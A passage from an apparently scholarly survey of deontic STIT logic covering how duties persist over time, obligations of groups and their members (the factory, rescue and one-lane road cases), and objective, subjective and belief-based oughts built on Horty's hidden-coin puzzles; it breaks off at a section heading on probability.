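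Their counterexamples both involve an agent who doesn't act optimally. A variant of the travel example shows how they work. At m₁ the agent ought to see to it that she is on the plane at the next moment. If she doesn't board, she reaches m₂, where she can't be on the plane and so no longer has a duty to be. This refutes the first pattern. For the second, suppose that at m₂ she can also take a train and arrive a day late, but that this would cause so much trouble that it is worth only 3, less than the 4 for a telephone call. At m₁ she ought to ensure that she visits her aunt sooner or later. At m₂ she still could, but calling would be better, so she no longer has a duty to visit.

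Three patterns hold for an agent who acts optimally at the present moment:

| What α ought to ensure now | Further condition | What α ought to ensure next |
|---|---|---|
| XA | none | A |
| FA | A is settled false now | FA |
| A ∨ XB | α's action guarantees ¬A | B |

These are valid but trivial, because α cannot break the duty that "carries over" in any of the three. By the rule of no choice between undivided histories, all the histories through the next moment belong to the action that α has just performed. If that action was optimal and α ought to ensure XA, then the action guarantees XA, so A is true at the next moment on every history through it. This means A is already settled there, and under cstit everyone ought to see to whatever is settled. The same reasoning applies to the other two rows, because FA and B are also settled by the time the duty carries over.

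In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) include an axiom that whatever all the agents together guarantee for the next moment is settled when that moment arrives.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had in mind a more interesting case, in which someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and does not go today, ought to go tomorrow. They prove a pattern of this kind that doesn't require the agent to act optimally. But the proof comes close to assuming the result, because it covers only models in which, whenever the agent misses the first chance and can still take the second, every optimal action includes taking the second.

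Strategies handle the case better. Suppose a visit on either day is worth 10 and no visit is worth 0. The dominance ought requires the agent to go today, because waiting could lead to either 10 or 0. This is too strict, since the duty was supposed to allow a choice of day. Among strategies, going today and waiting to go tomorrow are both worth 10, so both are optimal. The agent ought to go today or tomorrow and, after waiting, ought to go tomorrow. The agent could still violate this second duty by staying at home.

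### Duties that acts create

On Horty's account, an agent's duties depend only on the available actions and the values of the remaining histories. If two moments offer the same choices with the same values, the agent has the same duties at both, even if the agent made a promise before only one of them. For the promise to matter, the modeler has to lower the value of every history on which the agent breaks it. This gives the right duty but assumes that promises are binding without explaining why.

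Rong and Ding drop the values and, like van Berkel and Lyon, mark which of an agent's actions are allowed. They use such models to formalise the legal concepts of the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Hohfeld distinguished duties and claims from *powers*, which are abilities to change people's duties and claims. If O_b[b]p means that b ought to see to it that p, then a first approximation to a power of a is

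◇[a]X O_b[b]p

which means that a can see to it that at the next moment b has a duty to see to p. An order has this form. The doctor cannot make the nurse stay merely by choosing, since the agents are independent, but can put her under a duty to stay. In Rong and Ding's own example, b offers to sell a a phone. By accepting, a can bring it about that a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. The X is essential because nobody can change what anyone ought to do at the present moment. Which actions are allowed is already fixed when the agents choose.

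Rong and Ding acknowledge that ◇ expresses what someone can physically do, while Hohfeld separated legal power from physical ability. They therefore suggest another formula, under which it is settled, now and at all later times, that if agent a does a certain thing, a certain duty follows at the next moment. Their O also has a subscript only for the person who has the duty. A second subscript could identify the person to whom the duty is owed, which was missing in the example of Fred's promised dance, but they omit it because they have no principles for combining duties to different people.

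Their treatment of loans needs a small repair. A borrower has to pay interest every year until repaying the principal, and they express this with an "until" operator that requires the repayment to happen eventually. The formula is therefore false of a borrower who never repays, even though that borrower still owes the interest. A weaker "until", which allows the duty to continue forever, would be better.

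Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, take a more direct approach, with legal contracts in mind. The situation calculus is a logical language in which a situation is a sequence of actions performed from some starting point. Certain actions in their system produce duties. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again. Locking it ends that duty and creates a new one, to notify the manager, which ends when the agent does so. They state three principles:

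- An obligation-producing action creates its obligation in the situation that follows.
- An obligation stops when an action makes the required thing true.
- Otherwise it persists.

The formal rule for ending a duty does not seem to work as intended. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal alternatives to the present situation. After the agent notifies the manager, the new alternatives are supposed to be found by notifying the manager in each old alternative and keeping only the results in which the manager has *not* been notified. No result meets that condition, so no alternatives remain and everything is obligatory.

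Horty's framework lacks the principle of persistence, since a duty lasts only as long as the values of the remaining histories support it. But Kalala and colleagues make persistence too strong. In their system, if someone demolishes the unlocked door, the duty to lock it persists for ever because no later action can lock it. On Horty's account the duty ends when the door is demolished, because an agent ought to see to something only if one of the agent's available actions guarantees it.

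## Obligations of groups and of their members

Some duties fall on several people together, as when two people could lift a beam off someone but neither could do it alone. In his chapter *Group Oughts* (2001), Horty extends the dominance ought from individual agents to groups and examines how a group's obligations relate to those of its members. A group may have an obligation that none of its members has.

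### Group actions

A group Γ is any set of agents, whether or not they know one another. A group action combines one available action from each member and consists of the histories that belong to all of those actions. Independence of agents guarantees at least one such history. If α has two actions and β has three, the group {α, β} has six. Group actions divide the histories through a moment into cells, just as individual actions do, so the definitions of cstit and the dominance ought carry over, with Γ in place of a single agent. A state for Γ is one combination of choices by all the agents outside Γ.

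If two agents together see to it that A, it doesn't follow that each of them does, because "Ann and Ben see to it that A" is here one claim about a pair, not a conjunction of two claims. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) report in *The irreducibility of collective obligations* that the philosopher Christopher Kutz found this puzzling, since a true conjunction ordinarily has true conjuncts.

The reverse inference is valid. If some members of a group see to A, the whole group does, because adding members never enlarges the cell. So if a nurse ensures a patient's survival by staying, the group consisting of the nurse and a visitor asleep in the corridor also ensures it. Belnap, Perloff and Xu also describe a stricter kind of group agency, in which every member's contribution is essential.

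### Two factories on a river

Felix Pinkert describes two factory owners, Ann and Ben, who each employ 100 workers and whose waste flows into the same river. Waste from one factory is enough to kill all the fish and ruin a fishing community of 100 people. If only one owner produces cleanly, their factory can't compete and closes. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, translates the case into Horty's framework and values each outcome by the number of people who keep their livelihoods.

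| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann produces cleanly** | 300 | 100 |
| **Ann pollutes** | 100 | 200 |

The pair has four actions. There are no other agents, so the only state is the set of all histories, and the best action is the one worth 300. The pair therefore ought to see to it that neither factory pollutes.

For Ann, Ben's two choices are the states. Producing cleanly is better if Ben does the same (300 versus 100), but polluting is better if he pollutes (200 versus 100). Neither action dominates the other, so Ann is not obligated to produce cleanly or to pollute. The same is true of Ben.

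In 1980, Donald Regan made cases of this kind central to the debate about utilitarianism. In his version, two people each have a button. The result is best if both push, second best if neither does, and worst if only one does. The calculation is the same, since dominance uses only the order of the values. As a group, the two ought to push, but neither has a dominance obligation to push.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) can't represent this difference by adding "everyone" to its language. If it ought to be that everyone produces cleanly, it seems to follow that it ought to be that Ann does. Nair explains that this inference can fail in a quantified logic if somebody who actually exists is missing from an ideal world. But Ann and Ben exist in all the relevant worlds, so the inference doesn't fail for that reason in their case.

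### Blame and tasks

Tamminga and Hindriks assume that people are blameworthy only if they have broken an obligation. If both owners pollute, the pair has broken its obligation, but neither owner has broken a dominance obligation. On this assumption, the pair may be to blame even though neither owner is. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2019) considers conditions that would rule out such responsibility gaps.

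Tamminga and Hindriks propose distinguishing individual obligations from *member obligations*. Suppose Angela and Bob can save a drowning person if they both swim or both take a motorised dinghy, but not if they do different things. Neither of Angela's actions dominates the other, so she fulfils her individual obligation whichever she chooses. If the two adopt a plan to swim, however, Angela has a member obligation to swim. She would break that obligation by taking the dinghy, but she would not break any individual obligation.

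This is a sensible account of teams, but it requires the members to adopt a plan and to know that they have all adopted it. Pinkert stipulates that Ann and Ben cannot discuss a common strategy, so they have no plan and no member obligations, and the gap remains. Virginia Held argues that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do, but this helps only if they had a chance to decide together.

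Assigning a duty to a team therefore does not assign a task to any of its members. Angela and Bob can save the swimmer in two equally good ways, but they fail if they pick different ones. Somebody has to choose one optimal group action and tell each member their part in it.

One may also doubt that people who can't communicate have a group obligation. Horty rejects the duty to gamble because the agent can't choose to win. Likewise, neither Ann nor Ben alone can ensure that both factories run cleanly. The cases differ because the gambler needs luck, while the result at the river depends only on what the two owners do. But Horty's notion of group ability requires only that a suitable combination of actions exists, not that the members have any way of arriving at it.

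### Judging an action by what others in fact do

Unlike the dominance ought, which treats the other agents' choices as open, *orthodox act utilitarianism* takes them as given. At m/h it compares an agent's actions only in the state that contains h, meaning what the other agents do on that history. An action is right at m/h if no alternative would have been better in that state, and the agent ought to see to whatever every right action guarantees. This amounts to a conditional ought whose condition is what the other agents actually do.

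In the factory case, dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) classifies every action of either owner as right, while the orthodox theory's results for each owner differ between histories. The two theories give the same results for the owners as a group, because no one else's choices could matter.

| What happens | Value | Each owner, on the orthodox theory | The pair, on either theory |
|---|---|---|---|
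| Both produce cleanly | 300 | both act rightly | acts rightly |
| Both pollute | 200 | both act rightly | acts wrongly |
| Only one pollutes | 100 | both act wrongly | acts wrongly |

When both pollute, the orthodox theory implies that Ann ought to pollute, but also that the pair ought to ensure that she does not. Derek Parfit, whom Nair quotes, accepted that each person can act rightly while the two together act wrongly. He compared this to people who are each weak but together strong. The comparison shows that the position is coherent, but the advice is still awkward because Ann and the pair can't both follow it.

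Another example, which Holly Goldman and Lloyd Humberstone discussed, involves two drivers approaching each other on a one-lane road. They have no time to stop or communicate, and each must either swerve or continue. They avoid a collision only if exactly one swerves. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set out Horty's model:

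| | β swerves | β continues |
|---|---|---|
| **α swerves** | 0 | 1 |
| **α continues** | 1 | 0 |

Neither action dominates the other, so under dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), driver α has no duty either to swerve or to continue. Under the orthodox theory, α ought to swerve if β continues, and ought to continue if β swerves. If both continue and crash, α ought to have swerved, according to the orthodox theory.

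Horty connects the contrast with *moral luck*, the influence of factors outside people's control on how we judge them. The driver may regret continuing, but Horty thinks nobody can blame him for it, since either choice could have led to a crash. According to McNamara, the distinction seems to fit the way people waver about such cases, and may even explain it. It makes sense to use the dominance ought when deciding and the orthodox ought when looking back. But α can't work out from either one whether to swerve. The pair ought to ensure that exactly one driver swerves, and something else, such as a right-of-way rule, has to determine which.

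### What passes between a group and its members

Bartha reports that Horty proves that if a group's action is right under the orthodox theory, so is each member's. If one member, Ann, could have done better given what everyone else did, then the group could have done better by changing only her part, so its action was not right. But each member's action can be right when the group's is not, as in the case of the two polluters. According to McNamara, Horty also shows that certain arguments by Regan and Frank Jackson about groups are sound for the orthodox theory but not for DAU.

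Under DAU, every member of a group can act optimally without the group doing so, and vice versa. When both owners pollute, each acts optimally but the pair does not. For the reverse case, suppose that either Angela or Bob could save the drowning person alone, and that nothing else matters. If Bob swims and Angela stays on the beach, the pair acts optimally but Angela does not, because swimming was sure to save the person and staying was not.

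Tamminga and Hindriks study the corresponding questions about obligations, using models in which each outcome is either ideal (1) or not (0).

| Question about dominance obligations | Answer | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| If a group ought to see to A, must some member? | No | The factory owners |
| If a member ought to see to A, must the group? | No | Angela ought to swim, but the pair may leave it to Bob |
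| Can a group and its member have contradictory obligations? | No | See the argument below |
| Can two groups with no common member? | No | By independence, both can act optimally at once |
| Can two groups with a common member? | Yes | The three rescuers below |

The proof of the third answer starts with any optimal action of the group. If a member's part in it is dominated, an optimal action that dominates that part can replace it. The replacement does at least as well whatever anyone else does, so the new group action is optimal too. The member and the group can therefore always act optimally together, and on the histories where they do, A can't be both true and false. The argument also works with more than two values, as long as there are finitely many actions.

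The example in the last row involves three people: Angela, Bob and Charlotte. Angela and Bob can save the drowning person by both swimming. Charlotte is a weak swimmer, but only she can operate the dinghy. She and Bob can save the person by both using it.

1. For Angela and Bob, swimming together succeeds whatever Charlotte does, and every other combination can fail. They ought to see to it that Bob swims.
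2. For Bob and Charlotte, taking the dinghy succeeds whatever Angela does, and every other combination can fail. They ought to see to it that Bob does not swim.
3. The group of three has two ways of succeeding, so it has neither obligation.

Bob has no individual obligation either way, but he can't do his part for both pairs. Each pair treats the third person's choice as open, although all three want the same thing. This makes it hard to accept both obligations as guidance, and suggests that we have to decide which group is acting before asking what that group ought to do.

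Regan claimed that two statements are equivalent. The first is that every subgroup of a group that produces the best consequences also does so. The second is that large groups and the smaller groups within them never conflict. Tamminga and Hindriks compare the first with the principle that a group's obligations pass to its subgroups, which is invalid for the dominance ought. They compare the second with the principle that groups and their subgroups never have contradictory obligations, which is valid. The two statements are therefore not equivalent when translated into dominance obligations.

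These results leave open whether a more complicated statement about individuals could replace a statement about a group's obligation. Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte prove in *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency* that none can, even if it also includes statements about what groups bring about. Two models show why. In both, two people each go to the north or the south gate of a park. In the first, things go well exactly if they meet, and in the second, exactly if they don't. Neither action dominates the other for either person in either model, so their individual obligations are the same in both. They can also bring about the same things in both. But in the first model the pair ought to see to it that they meet, and in the second that they don't.

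Moral philosophers discuss a related question as the *Principle of Moral Harmony*. Fred Feldman formulates it as the claim that when all the members of a group do what they morally ought to do, the group benefits more than it would from any worse set of actions. DAU doesn't guarantee this, since both owners may pollute without violating a duty. Nair shows informally that a weaker principle holds: if one history is better than all the others, the agents' duties never rule it out. Another action could dominate an agent's action on that history only if it did at least as well in the same state, which is impossible. But this principle is much weaker than a guarantee that the agents will achieve the best result. Nair adds that Regan's work suggests no theory can provide that guarantee by evaluating actions alone, without also considering the agents' attitudes.

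### Rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians judge an action by the value of a general pattern of behaviour it belongs to. In outline, Horty's version counts an agent's action as right if it is that agent's part in an optimal action of the group of all agents. Under this rule, Ann and Ben must each produce cleanly, whatever the other does. McNamara compares Horty's version with Regan's theory of coordinated optimization.

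Rule utilitarianism and DAU can disagree. When either Angela or Bob could save the drowning person, rule utilitarianism permits Angela to stay on the beach, because staying is her part in an optimal pattern in which Bob swims. DAU does not permit her to stay, but both theories permit her to swim. Bartha reports that, more generally, if each theory classifies some action as right, at least one action is right under both. With finitely many actions, this follows from applying the replacement argument to the group of all agents.

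This version of rule utilitarianism solves the factory case because there is only one optimal pattern. The one-lane road has two optimal patterns, and a different driver swerves in each. Both drivers can therefore swerve, act rightly by this standard, and collide. Like Angela and Bob, they need a plan that selects one pattern.

### One scale of value or many

Ann and Ben may fail even though they rank the outcomes the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difficulty is that the agents want different things. Two suspects, α and β, can each stay silent or confess, and each cares only about their own punishment. The first number in each cell is the value for α and the second is for β.

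| | β stays silent | β confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **α stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **α confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent. Bartha's objection to a single scale of value applies here. If each history's value is the sum of the two suspects' payoffs, silence by both is worth 4, one confession 3, and two confessions 2. Staying silent then dominates confessing for both suspects, and the dilemma disappears. Bartha thinks Horty's theorem that rightness passes from groups to their members reflects the same limitation.

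van Berkel and Lyon point out that agents can have different obligations even with shared values, because their choices differ. This is true, but it does not answer Bartha, whose complaint is about conflicting interests.

A direct answer is to give agents and groups their own values. Kooi and Tamminga, in *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, extend Horty's logic this way by adding sentences of the form "group G ought to see to it that A in the interest of group F". We calculate dominance for G as before, but with F's values. If the pair's value is the average of its members' values, α's obligations are as follows.

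| In whose interest | What α ought to do | If β stays silent | If β confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| α's | confess | 3 against 2 | 1 against 0 |
| β's | stay silent | 2 against 0 | 3 against 1 |
| The pair's | stay silent | 2 against 1.5 | 1.5 against 1 |

The obligations to confess and to stay silent don't formally contradict each other, because they serve different interests. So the logic can express the dilemma, but it doesn't determine which interest α should serve. An egoist would call it a moral duty to confess in one's own interest, but a utilitarian would not.

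Giving each agent separate values also connects the orthodox theory with game theory. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome that no player could improve for themselves by changing only their own action. If each combination of actions leads to one outcome, the Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes at which every agent acts rightly in the orthodox sense, judged by their own values. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to confess. The factory case, with its shared values, has two equilibria, one where both produce cleanly and one where both pollute. The match is incomplete because, as Bentzen notes, everyone's actions together may still leave several outcomes open in a stit model.

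Turrini, Parent and colleagues later introduced contrary-to-duty obligations into games to deal with less than ideal decisions. They argued that in many games such obligations can summarise the choices by which coalitions reach optimal outcomes. *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof theory by Edi Pavlović and Frederik Van De Putte for undominated actions in two-player games.

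A drawback of averaging is that it depends on the distances between values, whereas Horty's dominance uses only their order. Suppose a suspect who confesses alone gets 5 instead of 3. Each suspect still ranks the four outcomes as before, but the pair's average when only one confesses rises to 2.5, above the 2 they average when both stay silent. α then no longer has a duty in the pair's interest to stay silent, and the pair ought to ensure that exactly one of them confesses.

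Bartha's suggestion to leave some histories incomparable avoids this. Suppose that one outcome is better for the pair only if it is at least as good for both suspects and better for one. Both staying silent is then better than both confessing, but neither better nor worse than only one confessing. The pair's only obligation is to ensure that they don't both confess, and changing the 3 to a 5 makes no difference.

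## Obligations of agents who do not know what their actions will do

In the factory example, Ann and Ben know what each combination of their choices would lead to, and are uncertain only about each other's choice. People are often also ignorant of settled facts, such as what a patient ate before reaching the hospital. The dominance ought doesn't reflect this ignorance, because it uses the histories through the actual moment even if the agent doesn't know which moment that is. A doctor who doesn't know how to stop a patient's bleeding may therefore have a duty to stop it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, hold that we should excuse such a doctor, and add knowledge to the logic to explain why.

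### Being able to win and knowing how to win

In Kenny's card example, the formula ◇[α cstit: A] could be true of a person who did not know which card to draw. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues call this *causal* ability without *epistemic* ability in *Doing Without Action Types* (2021).

To express knowledge, one adds a relation that links the moment/history pairs α can't tell apart. K_α A ("α knows that A") is true at m/h if A is true at every pair linked to m/h.

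Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, define an epistemic sense of ability, and they motivate it with two games. In both, β places a coin heads up or tails up, and α then bets on heads or tails. Let W mean that α bets correctly. In one game α can see the coin, and in the other β hides it. The available actions and their results are the same in both, but α knows how to win only if the coin is visible. A formula for epistemic ability should therefore be true in the first game and false in the second. None of the obvious candidates is:

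| Formula | Coin visible | Coin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[α cstit: W] | true | true |
| K_α◇[α cstit: W] | true | true |
| ◇K_α[α cstit: W] | false | false |

The second formula is true even when β hides the coin, because α knows that one of the two bets will win. The third, which means that α could knowingly see to a win, is false even when α sees the coin. In Horty and Pacuit's models, α can never tell apart two histories through the same moment, so α knows only what is already settled. α therefore doesn't know which bet α is placing, and so doesn't know that it guarantees a win.

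### Three bets on a hidden coin

In Horty's puzzles about obligation, the coin stays hidden and α has a third option, not betting. As Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe them, a correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in what α gets for not betting.

| | Coin is heads up | Coin is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet heads** | 10 | 0 |
| **Bet tails** | 0 | 10 |
| **Refrain, puzzle 1** | 5 | 5 |
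| **Refrain, puzzle 2** | 10 | 10 |
| **Refrain, puzzle 3** | 0 | 0 |

β has already placed the coin when α decides, so the dominance ought uses only one column, the one for the side that is actually up. Suppose we try to express what α ought to do given α's knowledge by putting K_α in front of the dominance ought.

In puzzle 1, the only optimal action is to bet on the side of the coin that is facing up. Whichever side that is, α ought to gamble, so α *knows* that α ought to gamble. This is the wrong result, because α does not know which bet to place and could lose a guaranteed €5.

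In puzzle 2, refraining pays as much as a correct bet and carries no risk, so α ought to refrain. But whichever side of the coin is up, betting on that side and refraining are both optimal. The dominance ought therefore doesn't require α to refrain, so α can't know of any such duty.

In puzzle 3, the optimal action is again the winning bet, so α knows that α ought to win but cannot knowingly win. "Ought implies can" holds for the dominance ought itself, since one of the bets guarantees a win. It fails when restricted to duties and abilities that α knows about.

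The puzzles depend on the order of events. If β placed the coin at the same moment as α bet, β's two choices would be states, and the dominance ought would compare α's actions across both columns. In puzzle 1, which has the same numbers as the example of meeting a friend at a park gate, α would have no duty to bet or to refrain. In puzzle 2 α would have a duty to refrain, and in puzzle 3 a duty to bet, though not to win. These results all seem right, and it is hard to see why they should change if β places the coin a second earlier and α still can't see it.

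### Action types

A choice cell represents a single performance at one moment. Betting heads when the coin is heads up and betting heads when it is tails up are therefore two separate cells, and an ordinary stit model doesn't mark them as the same kind of action. Horty and Pacuit add a set of *action types* and label each cell with one type. They also require α to have the same types available at any two moments that α can't tell apart.

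Their new operator, [α kstit: A], is true at m/h if the type of action that α performs there would guarantee A at every moment α can't tell apart from m. α has the epistemic ability to bring about A if ◇[α kstit: A] is true. If the coin is visible and heads up, α can rule out the moment at which it is tails up. Betting heads guarantees a win (W) at the only moment left, so ◇[α kstit: W] is true. If β hides the coin, α can't tell the two moments apart, and each type of bet loses at one of them, so the formula is false.

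Horty applies the same idea to obligation in *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019). In outline, he ranks types instead of cells. One type ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well at every moment that α can't rule out. In the epistemic sense, α ought to see to whatever every undominated type guarantees at all of those moments.

This solves the three puzzles. If we write the payoffs of a type as a pair, with the payoff for heads first, betting heads is (10, 0) and betting tails is (0, 10).

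- **Puzzle 1:** Refraining is (5, 5). None of the three types dominates another, so α has no duty to gamble.
- **Puzzle 2:** Refraining is (10, 10) and dominates both bets, so α ought to refrain.
- **Puzzle 3:** Refraining is (0, 0) and both bets dominate it, so α ought to bet. Neither bet guarantees a win, so α has no duty to win.

The results are the same as when β places the coin while α is betting. The moments that α can't rule out take the place of the states used in the dominance ought.

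### Objective and subjective oughts

*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) solves the puzzles without action types by assuming that α knows which bet α is placing. α can tell betting heads from betting tails, but can't tell betting heads on a coin that is heads up from betting heads on one that is tails up.

An action's *epistemic cluster* at a moment contains the histories through that moment that α can't tell apart from some history in the action. For example, if the coin is heads up, the cluster of "bet heads" at the moment where it is tails up is the set of histories on which α bets heads and loses. One action does at least as well as another in the subjective ordering if its cluster does at least as well at every moment α can't rule out. The *subjective ought*, ⊙ₛ[α cstit: A], is true if the clusters of every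 subjectively optimal action guarantee A at all of these moments. The pairs of numbers to compare and the results are the same as before.

The ordinary dominance ought remains in the logic as the *objective ought*. In puzzle 1, α still knows that α ought to gamble, but Broersen and Ramírez Abarca read this as knowledge of an objective duty. α has no subjective duty to gamble. Someone who had seen the coin would tell α to bet on a particular side, much as the bystander who knew about the drugged horse told the gambler to back Exploder.

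Three principles describe the subjective ought:

- K_α□A → ⊙ₛ[α cstit: A]. If α knows that A is settled, α subjectively ought to see to it. This is the familiar oddity of cstit.
- ⊙ₛ[α cstit: A] → ◇K_α[α cstit: A]. α has a subjective duty only if α can fulfil it knowingly. This rules out a duty to win in puzzle 3.
- ⊙ₛ[α cstit: A] → K_α□⊙ₛ[α cstit: A]. If α has a subjective duty, α knows that it is settled that α has it.

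The third principle suits an agent who never miscalculates, but an ordinary person may know all the payoffs and still not notice that one option dominates the others.

Neither ought implies the other. In puzzle 1, with the coin heads up, α objectively ought to bet heads but has no subjective duty to do so. In puzzle 2, α subjectively ought to refrain but has no objective duty to do so. Still, the two oughts never contradict each other if α has finitely many actions. If another action subjectively dominates an objectively optimal one, it does at least as well at every moment α can't rule out, including the actual one, so it is objectively optimal too. Because α has finitely many actions, repeatedly switching to a dominating action eventually leads to one that is optimal in both senses.

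The definitions from 2018 and 2019 are defective because they compare whole actions and leave out the states. As a result, they no longer require the doctor in the two-drug example to prescribe the better drug while the nurse decides whether to stay. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2021 article on beliefs restores the states.

### Are action types necessary?

Duijf and colleagues show that a standard stit logic with a knowledge operator can reproduce Horty and Pacuit's analysis. They take any of Horty and Pacuit's models and change only the relation that represents α's knowledge. In the new model, α can't tell two moment/history pairs apart exactly if α couldn't tell them apart before *and* performs the same type of action at both. They then delete the types and prove two equivalences for formulas A that contain no knowledge operators:

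| Original model, with types | New model, without types |
|---|---|
| [α kstit: A] | K_α[α cstit: A] |
| K_α A | K_α□A |

Epistemic ability therefore becomes ◇K_α[α cstit: A], the third formula in the table about the visible and hidden coins. It was false there only because α did not know which bet it was placing. In the new model of the visible coin, α can tell betting heads from betting tails, so the formula is true, though it is false when β hides the coin.

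The second equivalence reflects economists' distinction between *ex ante* knowledge, which is what an agent knows before taking the current action into account, and *ex interim* knowledge, which includes that action and its effects. In Horty and Pacuit's models, K_α expresses *ex ante* knowledge. In the new models, K_α expresses *ex interim* knowledge and K_α□ expresses *ex ante* knowledge.

The same construction turns Horty's epistemic ought into the subjective one. In the new model, an action's cluster at another moment contains exactly the histories on which α performs the same type of action at that moment, so ranking action types gives the same result as ranking clusters.

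Duijf and colleagues argue that action types explain little, because giving several actions the same label doesn't show what makes them the same kind of action. They also doubt that agents always have the same types available at moments they can't tell apart. For example, a person may not know whether a window is locked, and they can open it only if it isn't. Types also raise a problem for groups, since somebody would have to decide what a group's action types are. Without types, one can combine the existing definition of group action with those of group knowledge.

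Ramírez Abarca and Broersen make a more technical objection, that no finite set of axioms can express the condition that indistinguishable moments offer the same types. Duijf and colleagues, who include both of them, later weakened this objection by finding a single schema that expresses the condition in Horty and Pacuit's models: ◇[α kstit: A] → K_α◇[α cstit: A]. It means that if α has the epistemic ability to see to A, then α knows that α has the causal ability to do so. This shows that the condition itself does not prevent a complete axiomatization of models with types, though the schema alone does not provide one.

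The simulation is also limited because only one direction of the first equivalence holds if α may know more than what is settled in the original model. In addition, the construction uses the types to decide which pairs α can tell apart. Someone who models the coin game without types still has to decide that α cannot tell apart betting heads when the coin is heads up and betting heads when it is tails up, which is nearly the same decision as giving the two actions the same type.

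So for the coin puzzles, choosing between the two approaches is mostly a matter of convenience. Types are convenient for writing instructions, because one can tell a person or a program to "bet heads". They also match alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to reason about what players can achieve in a game. The approach without types has simpler operators, and Duijf and colleagues prove that finitely many axioms are enough for its logic of action and knowledge. It can also represent agents who know something about what others are doing at the same moment, as when a driver knows that the other cars will stop. But the logic of subjective oughts lacks this advantage, because it assumes that agents know nothing about the present moment beyond what their own action guarantees.

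### An ought based on beliefs

Suppose that refraining in puzzle 1 pays €9 instead of €5, and that α thinks heads and tails equally likely. Refraining seems clearly right, since a bet pays only €5 on average. But the payoffs of refraining, (9, 9), still don't dominate those of either bet, (10, 0) or (0, 10), so α has no subjective duty to refrain. Using types or clusters doesn't change this result, because both approaches rely on dominance.

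*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* gives each agent probabilities for moment/history pairs and uses expected value as the choice rule. For an action L of agent α, let I be the set of pairs that α can't tell apart while performing L. The expected value of L is

EU(L) = Σ P(h′ | I) × Value(h′)

where the sum covers all the histories in L's clusters. α then ought to see to whatever the actions with the highest expected value, and their clusters, guarantee.

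The main example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and otherwise deadly. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart contains a mistake, so the anaesthetist doesn't know this. She gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies.

| | The patient has not eaten | The patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
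| **Give the anaesthetic** | 1 | −1 |
| **Withhold it** | 0 | 0 |

The patient has eaten, so objectively the agent ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Subjectively she has no duty either way, because neither action dominates the other. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the patient's stomach is empty. Giving the anaesthetic then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and withholding it has an expected value of 0. According to her beliefs she ought to give it, which is a good reason to excuse her. The belief-based ought can therefore contradict the objective one, unlike the subjective ought.

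Expected value requires the modeller to decide how much worse a death is than a delayed operation, whereas dominance requires only the order of the outcomes. With the numbers in this example, the anaesthetist ought to risk killing the patient as soon as she thinks an empty stomach more likely than not. If death has a value of −100 instead of −1, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of −9.1 at the same 90 per cent confidence, and she ought to withhold it, although the order of the outcomes is the same.

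In this logic, an agent believes something if and only if she gives it a probability of 1, so an anaesthetist who is 90 per cent confident that the patient has an empty stomach doesn't believe it. The logic also has an operator for what an agent would believe after learning something new. Ordinary conditional probability is undefined if the new information had a probability of zero, so Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take conditional probabilities as basic. An anaesthetist who was certain that the patient had not eaten could then revise her beliefs if she learned that the patient had.

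The definition of expected value takes the agent's own action into account, with the less welcome consequence that the probability of a settled fact may depend on what the agent is doing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use this to show that the belief-based ought can contradict the subjective one as well. In their variant, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 if the patient has not eaten and 0 otherwise, while withholding it is worth 1 and 0 in the same two cases, so giving it dominates. Suppose the anaesthetist thinks the probability that the patient has not eaten is 0.9 if she withholds the anaesthetic and only 0.1 if she gives it. Withholding it then has an expected value of 0.9, and giving it has an expected value of 0.2.

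This is strange, because her decision can't change what the patient ate. If the chance of an empty stomach did not depend on her choice, giving the anaesthetic could never have the lower expected value. By the same calculation, a player in Newcomb's puzzle who trusts the predictor ought to take only the closed box, although its contents are already settled, but the subjective ought requires the player to take both. Anyone who agrees with Horty's framework about Newcomb's puzzle should therefore require that the probabilities of settled facts not depend on the agent's action.

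Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that their axioms for the whole system, with its operators for knowledge, belief and all three oughts, are sound and complete. The logic is also *decidable*, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. Both results matter for software that is supposed to check an agent's conduct against formal rules. However, they concern models that give every history three separate values, one for each kind of ought, so the objective and subjective oughts can contradict each other. These two oughts never contradict each other in any finite model with a single scale of value, the kind Horty's theory uses, but the axioms can't be used to prove this.

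The axioms for the belief-based ought are also the same as those for the subjective ought, apart from the symbol, and none of them connects the belief-based ought with belief. The proof system therefore can't derive what an agent ought to do from the agent's probabilities. To work that out, one has to calculate the expected values in the model.

### How much probability to add

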